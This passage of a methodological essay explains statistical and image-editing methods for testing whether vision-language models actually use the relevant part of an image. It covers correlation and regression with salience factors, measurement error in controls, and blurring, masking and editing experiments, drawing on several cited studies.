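| ViLT | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Oscar | 0.32 | 0.12 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| VinVL | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| ViLBERT | 0.28 | 0.11 | −0.16 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| CLIP | 0.20 | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

Of the 28 coefficients, 22 have a p-value of 0.02 or less, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce a coefficient so far from zero. But with 2,584 items, even weak correlations are significant, down to about ±0.04. The square of r is more informative because it gives the share of the variation in the margin that a straight line accounts for. That share is about 6% for CLIP's correlation with distance (r = −0.24), 9% for LXMERT's with detector confidence (r = 0.30), and 0.6% for the largest perplexity coefficient.

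Even 6% can make a noticeable difference to accuracy. Suppose the margin and the factor both follow a bell curve centred on zero, and their joint distribution is also normal. The difference in accuracy between the items where the factor favours the target and those where it favours the distractor is then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin |r|.$$

A coefficient of 0.24 in either direction gives a gap of about 15 percentage points, for example 58% against 42%. A coefficient of 0.30 gives a gap of 19 points, and 0.05 gives 3. CLIP's real margins won't follow a bell curve exactly, but the formula shows why a tester shouldn't dismiss CLIP's bias towards the centre.

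The size coefficients are probably too low to represent ordinary photographs, because the dataset's limit of a factor of two between the boxes weakens any correlation with size. If a wider set of photographs had k times the spread in size, with the same slope and the same scatter around the line, the coefficient would be

$$r_{\text{wide}} = \frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + k^2 r^2}}.$$

Suppose the logarithm of the size ratio varies evenly up to a ratio of 2 in one dataset and up to 8 in another. The second then has three times the spread, and CLIP's correlation of 0.14 would become 0.39. The limit on size ratio didn't apply to distance from the centre, so we can't conclude from the table that CLIP responds more to position than to size.

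The salience correlations, which Nikolaus and colleagues describe as small and of varying direction, vary with the models' accuracy. The four models with the lowest pair accuracy have larger margins when the target is larger and more central. The three most accurate models have almost no such tendency, or in UNITER's case a slight opposite one. Across the seven models, pair accuracy correlates with the size coefficient at −0.93. We would expect this if models that can't work out who is wearing the hat fall back on whoever stands out. But there are only seven models, and they differ in training data and design as well as in accuracy.

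The best models also have the strongest correlations with detector confidence. This isn't evidence against LXMERT, because both grounding and adding up detections would produce a positive coefficient. Separate coefficients for target and distractor could distinguish the two explanations, but Nikolaus and colleagues don't report them.

The perplexity coefficients are positive for six of the seven models, which implies that these models slightly prefer the less plausible sentence. A language prior would produce the opposite. Nikolaus and colleagues don't discuss the direction, but they may have subtracted in the other order or used a score that rises with plausibility. Either way, the effect is tiny, and resampling whole pairs might leave some of the coefficients of 0.05 indistinguishable from zero.

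They conclude that the models don't rely only on shallow patterns in the training text. For LXMERT, the pair accuracy of 57% is better evidence of this than a correlation coefficient based on another model's preferences.

A tester can estimate a model's fixed preference for one sentence over another, β, from the margins. In a counterbalanced pair, half the difference between the two margins equals β plus an error that depends on the two images. Averaging over all pairs with the same two sentences reduces this error. Nikolaus and colleagues found one such preference when they compared "sing" with "stand". The models consistently did better when "sing" was correct, as a fixed preference for that sentence would produce.

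### What a coefficient near zero can hide

A model that assigns scores at random has an expected correlation of zero with every factor, so its coefficients would look better than LXMERT's even though it does not connect the text to the image. A coefficient near zero therefore counts in a model's favour only if the model also scores well above chance. For example, VinVL's coefficient for detector confidence is 0.04, but its pair accuracy is only 30%.

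Opposite tendencies can also cancel out. A model might favour the larger person when the sentences differ in the noun and the smaller person when they differ in the predicate, and the overall coefficient would be zero.

A stronger check is to look at accuracy on adverse items, where the factor favours the wrong sentence. Take two invented models and a test in which the target is the larger figure in half the items and the distractor in the other half:

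| Model | Target larger | Distractor larger | Overall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 70% | 20 points |
| B | 95% | 45% | 70% | 50 points |

The models have the same overall accuracy, but model B does slightly worse than guessing when the larger figure is not the target. If the larger figure were the target in 80% of the items, model B would score 85% overall and model A 76%. Ranking by overall accuracy would then put model B first, even though it relies more on size.

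The gap can be interpreted as the share of items, w, on which a model follows size, provided the model is right on the same share g of the rest whichever figure is larger. Its accuracy is then w + (1 − w)g when the target is larger and (1 − w)g when the distractor is larger. On this interpretation, model A follows size on 20% of items and gets 75% of the rest right, while model B follows size on 50% and gets 90% of the rest right. B would be better at relating the hat to the man when it doesn't follow size, so it might gain more from training that discourages the shortcut. A real model may combine size with the hat's relation to the man on every item, in which case w and g are only a convenient summary.

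Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, applied this check to questions about which of two objects is farther from the camera. In most photographs, the farther object appears higher up. They called an item consistent if the farther object was higher and counter if it was lower, and set aside items in which the heights differed by less than 5% of the image. The benchmark EmbSpatial-Bench had 976 consistent items and 129 counter items, and the 3D part of CV-Bench had 363 and 65. The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of the models.

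| Model | EmbSpatial, consistent | EmbSpatial, counter | CV-Bench, consistent | CV-Bench, counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 73.3 | 41.7 | 98.1 | 90.8 |
| Molmo-7B | 63.5 | 34.9 | 93.1 | 75.4 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 49.0 | 27.1 | 74.4 | 40.0 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B, trained on 2 million spatial examples | 60.7 | 41.1 | 97.2 | 93.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.7 | 32.6 | 75.5 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained on 2 million spatial examples | 60.9 | 24.0 | 62.0 | 53.8 |

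Every model did better on the consistent items. The results for Qwen2.5-VL on EmbSpatial-Bench show how a skewed benchmark can mislead. Extra training raised its accuracy on the consistent and counter items combined from 52.1% to 56.6%, but when the two groups are weighted equally, its accuracy fell from 43.7% to 42.5%. The drop on the counter items is uncertain, because with only 129 items, chance could plausibly produce a nine-point fall.

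Min and colleagues conclude that the bias grows with more training data, but NVILA's gap on CV-Bench shrank from 34.4 points to 3.4. The gap also depends on the benchmark. Qwen3-VL-235B has a gap of 31.6 points on EmbSpatial-Bench and 7.3 on CV-Bench, where it gets nearly everything right. A preference for the higher object changes fewer answers when the other evidence about distance is strong.

A model can have a small gap because it performs poorly. Min and colleagues also built artificial scenes in which an object's height in the picture is independent of its distance. They scored each answer by the probability the model gave to the correct option, so chance is 0.5. After training on 80,000 spatial examples, Molmo had a gap of only 0.021, but its average score was 0.496. After 2 million examples, its gap was larger, at 0.073, but it was clearly better at judging distance, with an average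 score of 0.666.

A below-chance score on adverse items can show that a model is relying on a misleading cue. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, photographed a person looking at one of several objects on a table. GazeLLE, a vision model built to locate what people are looking at, was right 63% of the time when the head and eyes pointed to the same object, but only 16% of the time when they pointed to different objects. The second score is below chance, so GazeLLE must have been choosing wrong objects systematically, most likely the object the head was facing.

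Fathi and colleagues measure how far a model relies on a shortcut by the gap between two conditions of this kind. This measure is reliable only if the conditions are otherwise equally difficult.

### Testing several factors at once

Size and recognisability tend to rise together, so either could account for the other's correlation with the margin. A partial correlation estimates how far two quantities are related once a third is held constant. Write m for the margin, s for the size difference and c for the difference in detector confidence. The partial correlation between margin and size is

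$$r_{ms\cdot c} = \frac{r_{ms} - r_{mc}\,r_{sc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{mc}^2)(1-r_{sc}^2)}}.$$

Suppose the margin has a correlation of 0.30 with size and 0.30 with confidence, and that size and confidence have a correlation of 0.50 with each other. Then

$$r_{ms\cdot c} = \frac{0.30 - 0.30 \times 0.50}{\sqrt{(1-0.09)(1-0.25)}} \approx 0.18.$$

Before adjusting for confidence, size accounts for 9% of the variation in the margin. After the adjustment, it accounts for about 3% of the variation that confidence leaves unexplained.

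Size may affect performance partly by making the target easier to recognise, and holding confidence constant removes that part of the effect. The smaller figure is therefore not automatically the better one. The 0.30 indicates whether the model does better when the target is larger, while the 0.18 indicates whether size has any further effect among items where the hat and the glasses are equally easy to detect.

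An alternative that doesn't assume a linear relationship is to group items with similar values of one factor and compare within each group. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* did this for a method of detecting when a model has drawn a box round the wrong object. The method might have been picking up only on the box's shape and position, so the study sorted the items into 12 groups by what these predicted. The method's lead over a simpler one was 0.043 to 0.057 within groups and 0.049 to 0.063 without grouping, so the boxes' geometry explained little of the lead.

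With more than two or three factors, regression is more practical. Models that write answers often provide no margin, only a right or wrong answer, so the natural choice is logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a correct answer. For counterbalanced pairs, a suitable form is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})} = b_0 + \sum_j b_j x_j + u_p + t\,v_k.$$

Each x is one of the measured factors, rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. The term u allows some pairs to be easier than others. The term v stands for a fixed preference between the two sentences. Its multiplier t is 1 when the first sentence is correct and −1 when the second is. Statisticians call u and v random effects, and a regression that includes them is a mixed-effects model. The model estimates how much the pairs vary instead of fitting a separate constant for each one.

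A coefficient of 0.40 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5 for each standard deviation of the factor. This raises accuracy from 70% to 78%, but from 95% only to 97%. When raw margins are available, a linear regression that predicts the margin is usually better, since it also uses the size of each margin.

In their gaze study, Zhang and colleagues showed each model 1,360 photographs, each with 16 prompts. That gave 21,760 answers per model, but 16 answers about one photograph carry much less information than one answer about each of 16 photographs, so their regression has random effects for the photograph, the prompt and the set of objects on the table. It predicts how far the chosen object was from the correct one, as a share of the largest possible error. All five general-purpose models they tested made larger errors when the objects stood closer together. A model that ignored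 the image would not be expected to show this pattern, so even the models that performed close to chance were evidently using some information from the image.

The same approach can pool several models. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) tested whether a verb that narrows what may follow makes CLIP favour the right object before the sentence names it. The study fitted a separate regression for each of four CLIP models, then a joint one with random effects for the sentences and the models. Four models are too few to estimate how much models vary, so the separate results still matter.

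In *World-to-Words*, Ma and colleagues used linear regression to test their eight predictors of word learning. For each predictor, they compared the full regression with one that left it out. If L is the likelihood, the probability that a fitted regression gives to the data, the test statistic is

$$D = 2\,(\log L_{\text{full}} - \log L_{\text{without}}).$$

A large value means that the other seven predictors can't make up for the missing one. A word's perplexity under a text-only model predicted how hard the word was for the vision-and-language models to fill in. Box size and the number of other objects in the picture had little relation to that difficulty, but they did predict how accurately the models located the object.

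A regression with many correlated factors can produce coefficients with unexpected signs. The models in *World-to-Words* did worse on concrete words but better on words that easily bring a picture to mind, although ratings of concreteness and imageability usually rise together. With only 60 words in the main test set, the regression may have had too little data to separate two such similar ratings.

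The direction of an effect can also depend on the task. In *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) showed two models single objects with the rest of the scene replaced by a grey background. The models had to name the kind of scene, say whether it was indoors or outdoors, and name the object. The table gives the factor by which the odds of a correct answer change for each standard deviation increase in object size. The regression also controls for how much removing the background changed the model's internal representation of the object.

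| Task | LLaVA 1.5 | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of scene | 1.47 | 1.56 |
| Indoors or outdoors | 3.83 | 2.50 |
| Name of the object | 0.69 | 1.17 |

Larger objects made it much easier to tell indoors from outdoors, but LLaVA was worse at naming them. Perhaps large things are harder to recognise without their surroundings. The small benefit of size for InternVL3.5 on naming is doubtful. Its p-value is 0.044, and the true uncertainty is probably greater because the 2,392 objects come from only 1,004 images and the regression has no term for objects from the same image. A tester who assumes that size always helps and looks only for a positive coefficient would miss a result like LLaVA's.

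### When a control contains measurement error

The partial correlation of 0.18 fully controls for recognisability only if detector confidence measures it perfectly. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) illustrate the problem of an imperfect control with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both increase on hot days. In simulated data for 120 days, the correlation between the two was 0.49. Holding the recorded temperature constant reduced it to −0.02, so the heat explained all of it. But when they instead held constant people's ratings of how hot it felt, a correlation of 0.33 remained, because the ratings captured only part of the variation in temperature and the rest still linked ice cream sales to the deaths. This false effect was statistically significant in 92% of 10,000 simulations.

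Detector confidence resembles those ratings. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that comes from the real property and not from error. If the confidence scores have a reliability of α, the correlations with true recognisability are r_mc/√α and r_sc/√α. Putting these into the formula for the partial correlation, with the same figures as before, gives:

| Assumed reliability of detector confidence | Partial correlation between margin and size |
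|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | −0.14 |

If the reliability is 0.5, size has no separate relation to the margin, and the 0.18 comes entirely from measurement error in the control. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis over a range of assumed reliabilities in this way when there is only one measure of the control. A tester who can defend a reliability of at least 0.8 can still conclude that size matters separately, but otherwise the result is open.

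Running a second detector gives a rough estimate of reliability. If the two detectors make independent errors of similar size, the correlation between their confidences equals the reliability of either one. Detectors trained on the same photographs are likely to share errors, which would make the estimate too high. A detector trained on other data, or people's judgements, would be a better choice.

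A larger benchmark doesn't help, because more items only make the estimate more precise around the wrong value. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a test at the 5% level would find an effect that doesn't exist. With 300 observations, correlations of 0.4 and a reliability of 0.4, the rate was 19%. With 3,000 observations, it was 48%, even though the correlations were only 0.3. A reliability of 0.8 lowered the second figure to 16%, still three times the intended rate. A dataset of 2,584 items is close in size to the 3,000-observation case.

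For the same reason, two factors can both remain significant in one regression without having separate effects. Box size and detector confidence could both be imperfect measures of how visible the hat is. Each would then add information the other lacks, and both would be significant even if only visibility mattered. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's examples, with 300 observations and a reliability of 0.8, the regression wrongly indicates separate effects more than 65% of the time.

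They also warn against concluding that one measure predicts better than another because only the first is significant. The same applies to comparing models. If size is significant for Oscar but not for ViLT, the tester still has to test the difference between the two coefficients, for example by computing both on each resampled set of pairs.

### Why a non-significant difference doesn't show a match

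The check with adverse items needs two groups of photographs with equally large targets. Testers often compare the average target size in the two groups and declare them matched if a significance test gives a p-value above 0.05.

Sassenhagen and Alday (2016), in *A common misapplication of statistical inference*, found that many articles in one journal of language and the brain treated a non-significant result as proof that materials or participants were matched. Of 86 articles that reported known properties of their materials or participants, 58 also tested them for significance, and 47 of those 58 drew this conclusion from a non-significant result.

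The test uses a sample from each of two larger populations to estimate whether those populations differ. It is unnecessary here because the tester has measured every target in both groups and already knows the difference between them. The p-value also doesn't show whether that difference affects the model's answers.

The p-value depends heavily on the number of items. With 20 items in each group, a test misses a difference of half a standard deviation about two times in three, so a small benchmark can pass with badly matched groups. With 1,292 in each group, a difference of 0.08 standard deviations is significant, so a large benchmark can fail because of a difference that may be too small to matter.

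Sassenhagen and Alday recommend matching the groups as closely as is practical, reporting the means and spread, and adding the property to the final regression. The regression then shows roughly how much the mismatch matters. Suppose the targets are 0.2 standard deviations larger in one group, and one standard deviation of target size changes accuracy by five percentage points. The mismatch then accounts for about one point, which would explain very little of model B's 50-point gap but a third of a three-point gap.

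## Changing the relevant part of the image

A model can pass every check so far and still answer for the wrong reason, because a tester can only rule out shortcuts that someone thought to measure. Suppose the man in the hat is on a beach, and in the partner photograph the man wears glasses and is in an office. A model that associates beaches with hats and offices with glasses gets both right. Its margins may be unrelated to the size of the figures, the visibility of the hat or the plausibility of the sentences.

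Positive evidence of grounding comes from changing the picture. The answer should change when the evidence for it changes, and stay the same when something irrelevant changes. A tester needs both results, because a model that answers at random also changes its answer when the evidence changes, just as often as it does otherwise. The difference between the two rates captures this:

$$D = P(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{relevant change}) - P(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{irrelevant change}).$$

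If changing the relevant part of the image makes a different answer correct, D is close to 1 for a grounded model and 0 for a model that ignores the image.

### Blurring the evidence

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of the picture that each question asks about. A program extracted the main noun from the question, and a detector and a second program located the object and traced its outline. If the detector found nothing with enough confidence, Zhang blurred the whole picture. The effect on the model is

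$$\text{VSI} = \sum_a p(a)\,\log\frac{p(a)}{p'(a)},$$

where p(a) is the probability that the model's answer begins with token a when it sees the original picture, and p′(a) is the probability when it sees the blurred one. The sum is zero if the blur makes no difference. Zhang counts a question as insensitive if the sum is below 0.05, which allows "yes" to fall from 90% to about 78%.

The study tested six open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on four benchmarks. Three test perception. POPE asks whether a named object is in a photograph, MMVP uses pairs of pictures that CLIP confuses, and HallusionBench includes charts and illusions. The fourth, MMStar, tests multiple-choice reasoning, and Zhang always blurred the whole picture there because the detector was unreliable on diagrams. Across the 18 combinations of model and perception benchmark, the share of insensitive questions ranged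 from 40% to 97%.

These models use images. When Zhang blurred the whole picture for 200 questions, Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive to the blur on only 6% of them, compared with 41.5% when the blur covered only the relevant region. The rest of the image may therefore have been enough to answer many of the questions, or the blurred region may still have shown what the question asked about.

Zhang rules out the second explanation on the grounds that the blur is still detectable in the output of the vision encoder, the part of the model that first processes the picture. On 83 questions to which Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive, a simple classifier trained on each model's encoder output told blurred pictures from clear ones 72–79% of the time. Blurring changed the models' most likely first token on only 2–11% of the same questions.

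But a blur can be detectable without making the object unrecognisable. A person can notice that a hat is out of focus and still see that it is a hat. Zhang also subtracts the second percentage from the first and reports a gap of 66 to 71 points. A classifier that only guessed would be right half the time, which would still produce a gap of 39 to 48 points.

The tester can check whether a blur is strong enough by showing people the blurred region and asking what it contains, or by increasing the blur in steps. Zhang tried three strengths and found that the questions ranked in a similar order at each, but a similar ranking doesn't show how many questions would remain insensitive to the blur at the strongest setting.

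Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, blurred whole pictures at seven increasing strengths, the last of which made outlines unrecognisable. They tested three open models on twelve benchmarks and counted an answer as unchanged only if it stayed the same at every step. Averaged over the benchmarks, 28.7% to 48.1% of answers were unchanged, depending on the model. Comparing only the clearest and most blurred pictures would have raised this range to 45.2% to 57.6%, because some answers changed and then changed back.

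Requiring that an answer never change makes lucky matches rare if the model guesses afresh each time, but not if it has a default answer for pictures it can't make out. On RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, about half of the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were correct. Overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%. A model that answered accurately from every clear picture and said "no" to every blurred one would produce similar figures, assuming that about half the correct answers are "no".

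Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, found direct evidence of a default to "no". When they ran POPE with completely black pictures, four of their seven models answered "no" to every question. We therefore learn little from an unchanged "no" about whether the model used the original picture. Blurring pictures for which the correct answer is "yes" is more informative, because a model that answered correctly will then change its answer if it defaults to "no".

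### Masking the evidence, and masking something else

Lan and colleagues took this approach with POPE questions whose correct answer was "yes". They blacked out either the exact shape of the object asked about or the whole rectangle around it. They also used an image editor to replace the object with something unrelated, which makes "no" the correct answer. After they removed failed edits, 117 pictures remained. The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers from each model.

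| Model | Original | Shape blacked out | Rectangle blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |

A black patch in the exact shape of a baseball glove is still evidence of a baseball glove, so the results in the second column are less damning than they look. Blacking out the whole rectangle removes the outline, and "yes" becomes less common. But the glove could still be hidden behind the rectangle. Qwen3-VL-8B answered "yes" 84% of the time with the rectangle blacked out, but only 34% of the time when another object was visible in the same place. This suggests that it was using that region, and that with the rectangle blacked out it had probably inferred from the rest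 of the scene that the glove was there.

A model's answer can also stay the same while its preference for that answer weakens. In the supplement to *Seeing without Looking*, blacking out the shape reduced the average margin of "yes" over "no" from 4.56 to 2.20, and blacking out the rectangle reduced it to 1.14. The tester should therefore report the margin as well as the answer where probabilities are available.

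When an answer does change, the model may be reacting to the black rectangle itself. Masking an equal area elsewhere in the image tests for this. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, with 452 yes/no questions about findings on chest X-rays. They masked the regions that radiologists had marked as the evidence, and placed the control mask either in a far corner or, where possible, at the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest. They also replaced the whole X-ray with another patient's. The table shows the percentage of each model's correct answers that changed.

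| Model | Marked region masked | Corner masked | Matching position masked | X-ray with the same label | X-ray with the opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5 | 5.6 | 15.3 | 23.9 | 53.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8 | 3.0 | 9.6 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5 | 9.8 | 13.5 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| RAD-DINO | 6.3 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 17.7 | 59.5 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | too few | too few | too few | 13.6 | 15.0 |
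| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The result depends heavily on the position of the control mask. For Qwen3-VL-32B, masking the marked region changed the answer only 4 percentage points more often than masking the mirrored position on the other lung, so most of the changes could be reactions to a black rectangle on the lungs. A mask in the corner of the image underestimates this reaction because it covers little of interest. The mirrored mask can overestimate it, since some diseases affect both lungs and the mask may hide real evidence.

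MedGemma's answer stayed the same in 66.5% of cases, but this does not show that it ignored the X-ray, because much of the evidence evidently lay outside the masked rectangles. Two radiologists read 100 of the masked X-rays, with instructions to judge from the rest of the image if the rectangle covered what they needed. One changed 38.4% of his correct answers and the other changed 13.3% of hers. The three general and medical multimodal models that used the image changed between 20.5% and 27.7% on the same X-rays. The first radiologist judged only half of the rectangles to be accurate, and on those X-rays he changed 62.2% of his correct answers.

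Human readers are therefore the best control for evidence elsewhere in the picture. In everyday photographs, the evidence is usually an object, so a simpler control is to mask every example of it, including, say, a second hat hanging on the wall.

Masking alone can be misleading, as the results for RAD-DINO show. This classifier receives only the image, so it cannot guess from the question, yet masking the marked region changed only 6.3% of its correct answers. Replacing the X-ray with one that had the opposite label changed 59.5%, the highest rate in the table. RAD-DINO was clearly using the X-ray, though not necessarily the part a radiologist would point to.

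### Substituting a different picture

The last two columns of the table show how often each system changed its answer when the X-ray was replaced with a different one. These tests use no black rectangles. If all the labels were correct, a perfect reader would keep its answer when the new X-ray had the same label and change it when the label was the opposite. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" whatever it was shown. Mistral changed 15.0% of its answers when the label changed and 13.6% when it stayed the same, so the first figure is weak evidence that it used the image. Four systems changed about half of their answers when the label changed and about a quarter or less when it stayed the same, so their answers partly follow the label.

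The models may still follow something that accompanies the disease. Lotfinia and colleagues matched the X-rays only on the finding being tested, so the replacement could also differ in other diseases, medical devices and the angle of the X-ray. For the four systems that used the image, the difference between the two rates was 23 to 42 percentage points overall, and 16 to 34 points on the questions where all three X-rays had the same angle. Substitution can therefore show that a model's answer depends on the picture, but not which part it depends on.

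Replacing the image with an unrelated one is even less informative. Wang, Wang and Ding (2026), in *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested 13 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark. Median accuracy was 85.4% with the right image and 36.1% with an image from another question. Compared with giving no image, the unrelated image lowered accuracy by a median of 5.0 points, while replacing the visual input with random noise lowered it by 2.1 points.

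The models encoded the unrelated image, and its content led to wrong answers. A classifier could identify the image's category from the visual input to the language model 74–79% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. To check that the models weren't simply sensitive to any disturbance, the study shuffled the pieces of the correct image's representation, which lowered scores by only 0.8 points. The three smallest models were an exception to the main result, as noise lowered their scores more than an unrelated image did.

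An unrelated photograph is not a neutral substitute for a missing one, because it may support a wrong option and so lower a model's accuracy even if the model made little use of the right picture. It is safer to try more than one kind of filler. In *ASTERISM*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this for questions about several images, first covering the hidden images with grey and then replacing them with images from other questions. They reached the same conclusion both times.

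### Making another answer correct

Editing the scene removes much of this ambiguity, because it replaces the evidence for one answer with evidence for another. In the experiment by Lan and colleagues, the correct answer was "no" once another object had replaced the glove, but the models still answered "yes" 27–63% of the time. The same models wrongly answered "yes" only 1–12% of the time on unedited pictures that lacked the object in question, though that version of the test also offered "unknown" as an answer. The most likely reason for the difference is that the rest of the edited scene still suggested the missing object, as a beach might suggest a hat.

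A strong expectation can override the edit almost completely. Zhou and colleagues used 197 pairs of pictures in which the edit changes a familiar number, for example by giving an ostrich a third leg. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the original pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138 originals, it gave the same answer after the edit.

They also trained classifiers to read the count from the model's internal state at each layer. When the 3B model gave the familiar number, a classifier at some intermediate layer favoured the correct one in about half of the cases. For the 7B model, the share was 62.5%. This is better evidence of unused information than Zhang's result, because the classifiers recovered the answer to the question and not just the fact that the picture had changed.

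*VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of newer models. It has 687 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair come with the same question, but a small difference between them changes the correct answer. The difference may be in the number of objects, a colour or printed value, a position, or a rule such as the angle of a mirror in a diagram. Programs drew 515 of the pairs from scratch, so these contain no traces of editing. The other 172 were made by editing existing pictures.

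Besides pair accuracy, the study reports a collapse rate, which is the share of pairs with at least one correct answer in which the model gives the same answer to both pictures. The table gives both measures, in per cent, for some of the 24 models.

| Model | Pair accuracy | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.2 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.6 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.2 | 13.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.5 | 18.4 |
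| Kimi K2.6 | 41.6 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 23.3 | 50.6 |

GPT-4o (2024) gave the same answer for both pictures in half of these pairs, while the best models of mid-2026 rarely did. GPT-5.5 failed 21.4% of all pairs, but at most about a quarter of those failures came from answering correctly for one picture and repeating that answer for the other. Most of its failures therefore came from misreading the pictures rather than from not responding to the change.

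Kimi K2.6 has the lowest collapse rate despite failing most of the pairs. It may often have detected a change without working out the new answer. The measure also excludes empty replies, so a model that runs out of space before answering can appear responsive. A low collapse rate is good evidence of grounding only if pair accuracy is high.

The two pictures should also be shown in separate conversations, because a model that repeats its earlier answer may still be able to use the image when it starts afresh. When the second picture followed the first in the same conversation, Qwen3.6-Plus's pair accuracy fell from 80.2% to 49.3%, although Gemini 3.1 Pro's barely changed.

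### Checking the edits

Image editors can leave part of an object behind, alter a face elsewhere in the picture or add unnatural textures, and any of these mistakes could change a model's answer. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) checks for them by outlining the intended region, then requiring enough change inside the outline and very little outside it.

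*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies similar filters to pictures after an editor has removed one object. It rejects an edit if more than 20% of the pixels changed, or if less than half of the changed area belongs to the object. Only 35.5% of the candidates from one dataset and 41.1% from the other passed. In a sample of 60 pairs, three people judged that the right object had been removed in 93.3% of cases and that the question still made sense in 86.1%. Automatic filters therefore don't replace a human check, especially on a small benchmark.

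To control for editing traces, the same study passes the original picture through the editor with an instruction to preserve the content, then measures how much the model's probabilities shift. Removing an object shifted them more than this reconstruction did, so editing traces can't account for the whole effect. But reconstruction doesn't require the editor to invent what was behind an object, so removing an object irrelevant to the question is a closer control. The study also compares these removals with removals of relevant objects.

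For some questions, the tester doesn't need an image editor. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) mirrors the picture for questions whose answer is "left" or "right", which reverses the answer. When an editor is needed, cost is no longer much of an obstacle. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) instructs an editor to make a single local change that turns a wrong option into the right one, and obtained 4,396 edited pictures from 5,079 attempts for about 643 yuan.

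### The man in the hat, step by step

In this example, the man in the photograph wears a hat and carries a bag, and the woman beside him wears glasses. The table shows how five imaginary models would answer "Is the man wearing a hat?" as the picture changes. One grounds its answer, one checks only that the picture contains a man and a hat, one relies on the setting, one always answers "yes", and one answers "yes" unless the picture looks altered.

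| Picture | Grounded | Man and hat present | Setting | Always "yes" | "Yes" unless altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Hat blurred beyond recognition | unsure | no | yes | yes | no |
| Equal area of background blurred | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Unrelated photograph of an empty kitchen | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Bag moved from the man to the woman | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
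| Hat moved from the man to the woman | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

Moving the hat to the woman separates the grounded model from one that only looks for a man and a hat, because the picture still contains both, in the same setting, and only the relation between them has changed. Blurring the hat cannot separate the two, since it removes evidence that both models use. The model that reacts to alterations also gets the moved hat right, but it wrongly changes its answer when the bag moves, which is irrelevant to the question.

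Editing in the other direction also checks whether a model answers "no" to anything that looks altered. If the woman wears the hat in the original photograph and the editor moves it to the man, the correct answer changes from "no" to "yes", so a model that does this will fail.

A model like CLIP, which only scores sentences, needs a different final edit. With the hat on the woman, "A man is wearing a hat" and "A man is wearing glasses" are both false, so the tester has to move the glasses to the man as well. This produces a counterbalanced pair of images with the same people and background, which is very hard to find among ordinary photographs.

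The position of the blur also matters when the model chooses between these two sentences. If the blur covers only the hat, the man's face still shows that he isn't wearing glasses, so a grounded model should still prefer the hat sentence, though by a smaller margin. Covering his whole head removes the evidence about both the hat and the glasses. Blurring the woman's glasses should leave the margin unchanged, unless the model uses them as evidence about the man.

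If a model still answers "yes" after the hat has moved, the tester can ask whether the woman is wearing a hat. If the model answers "yes" again, it has probably detected the hat but not identified who is wearing it. If it answers "no", it may be relying on learned expectations, or the hat may have become too small to recognise on a woman standing further back. Enlarging her and the hat together, and enlarging the original photograph to match, would help distinguish these explanations.
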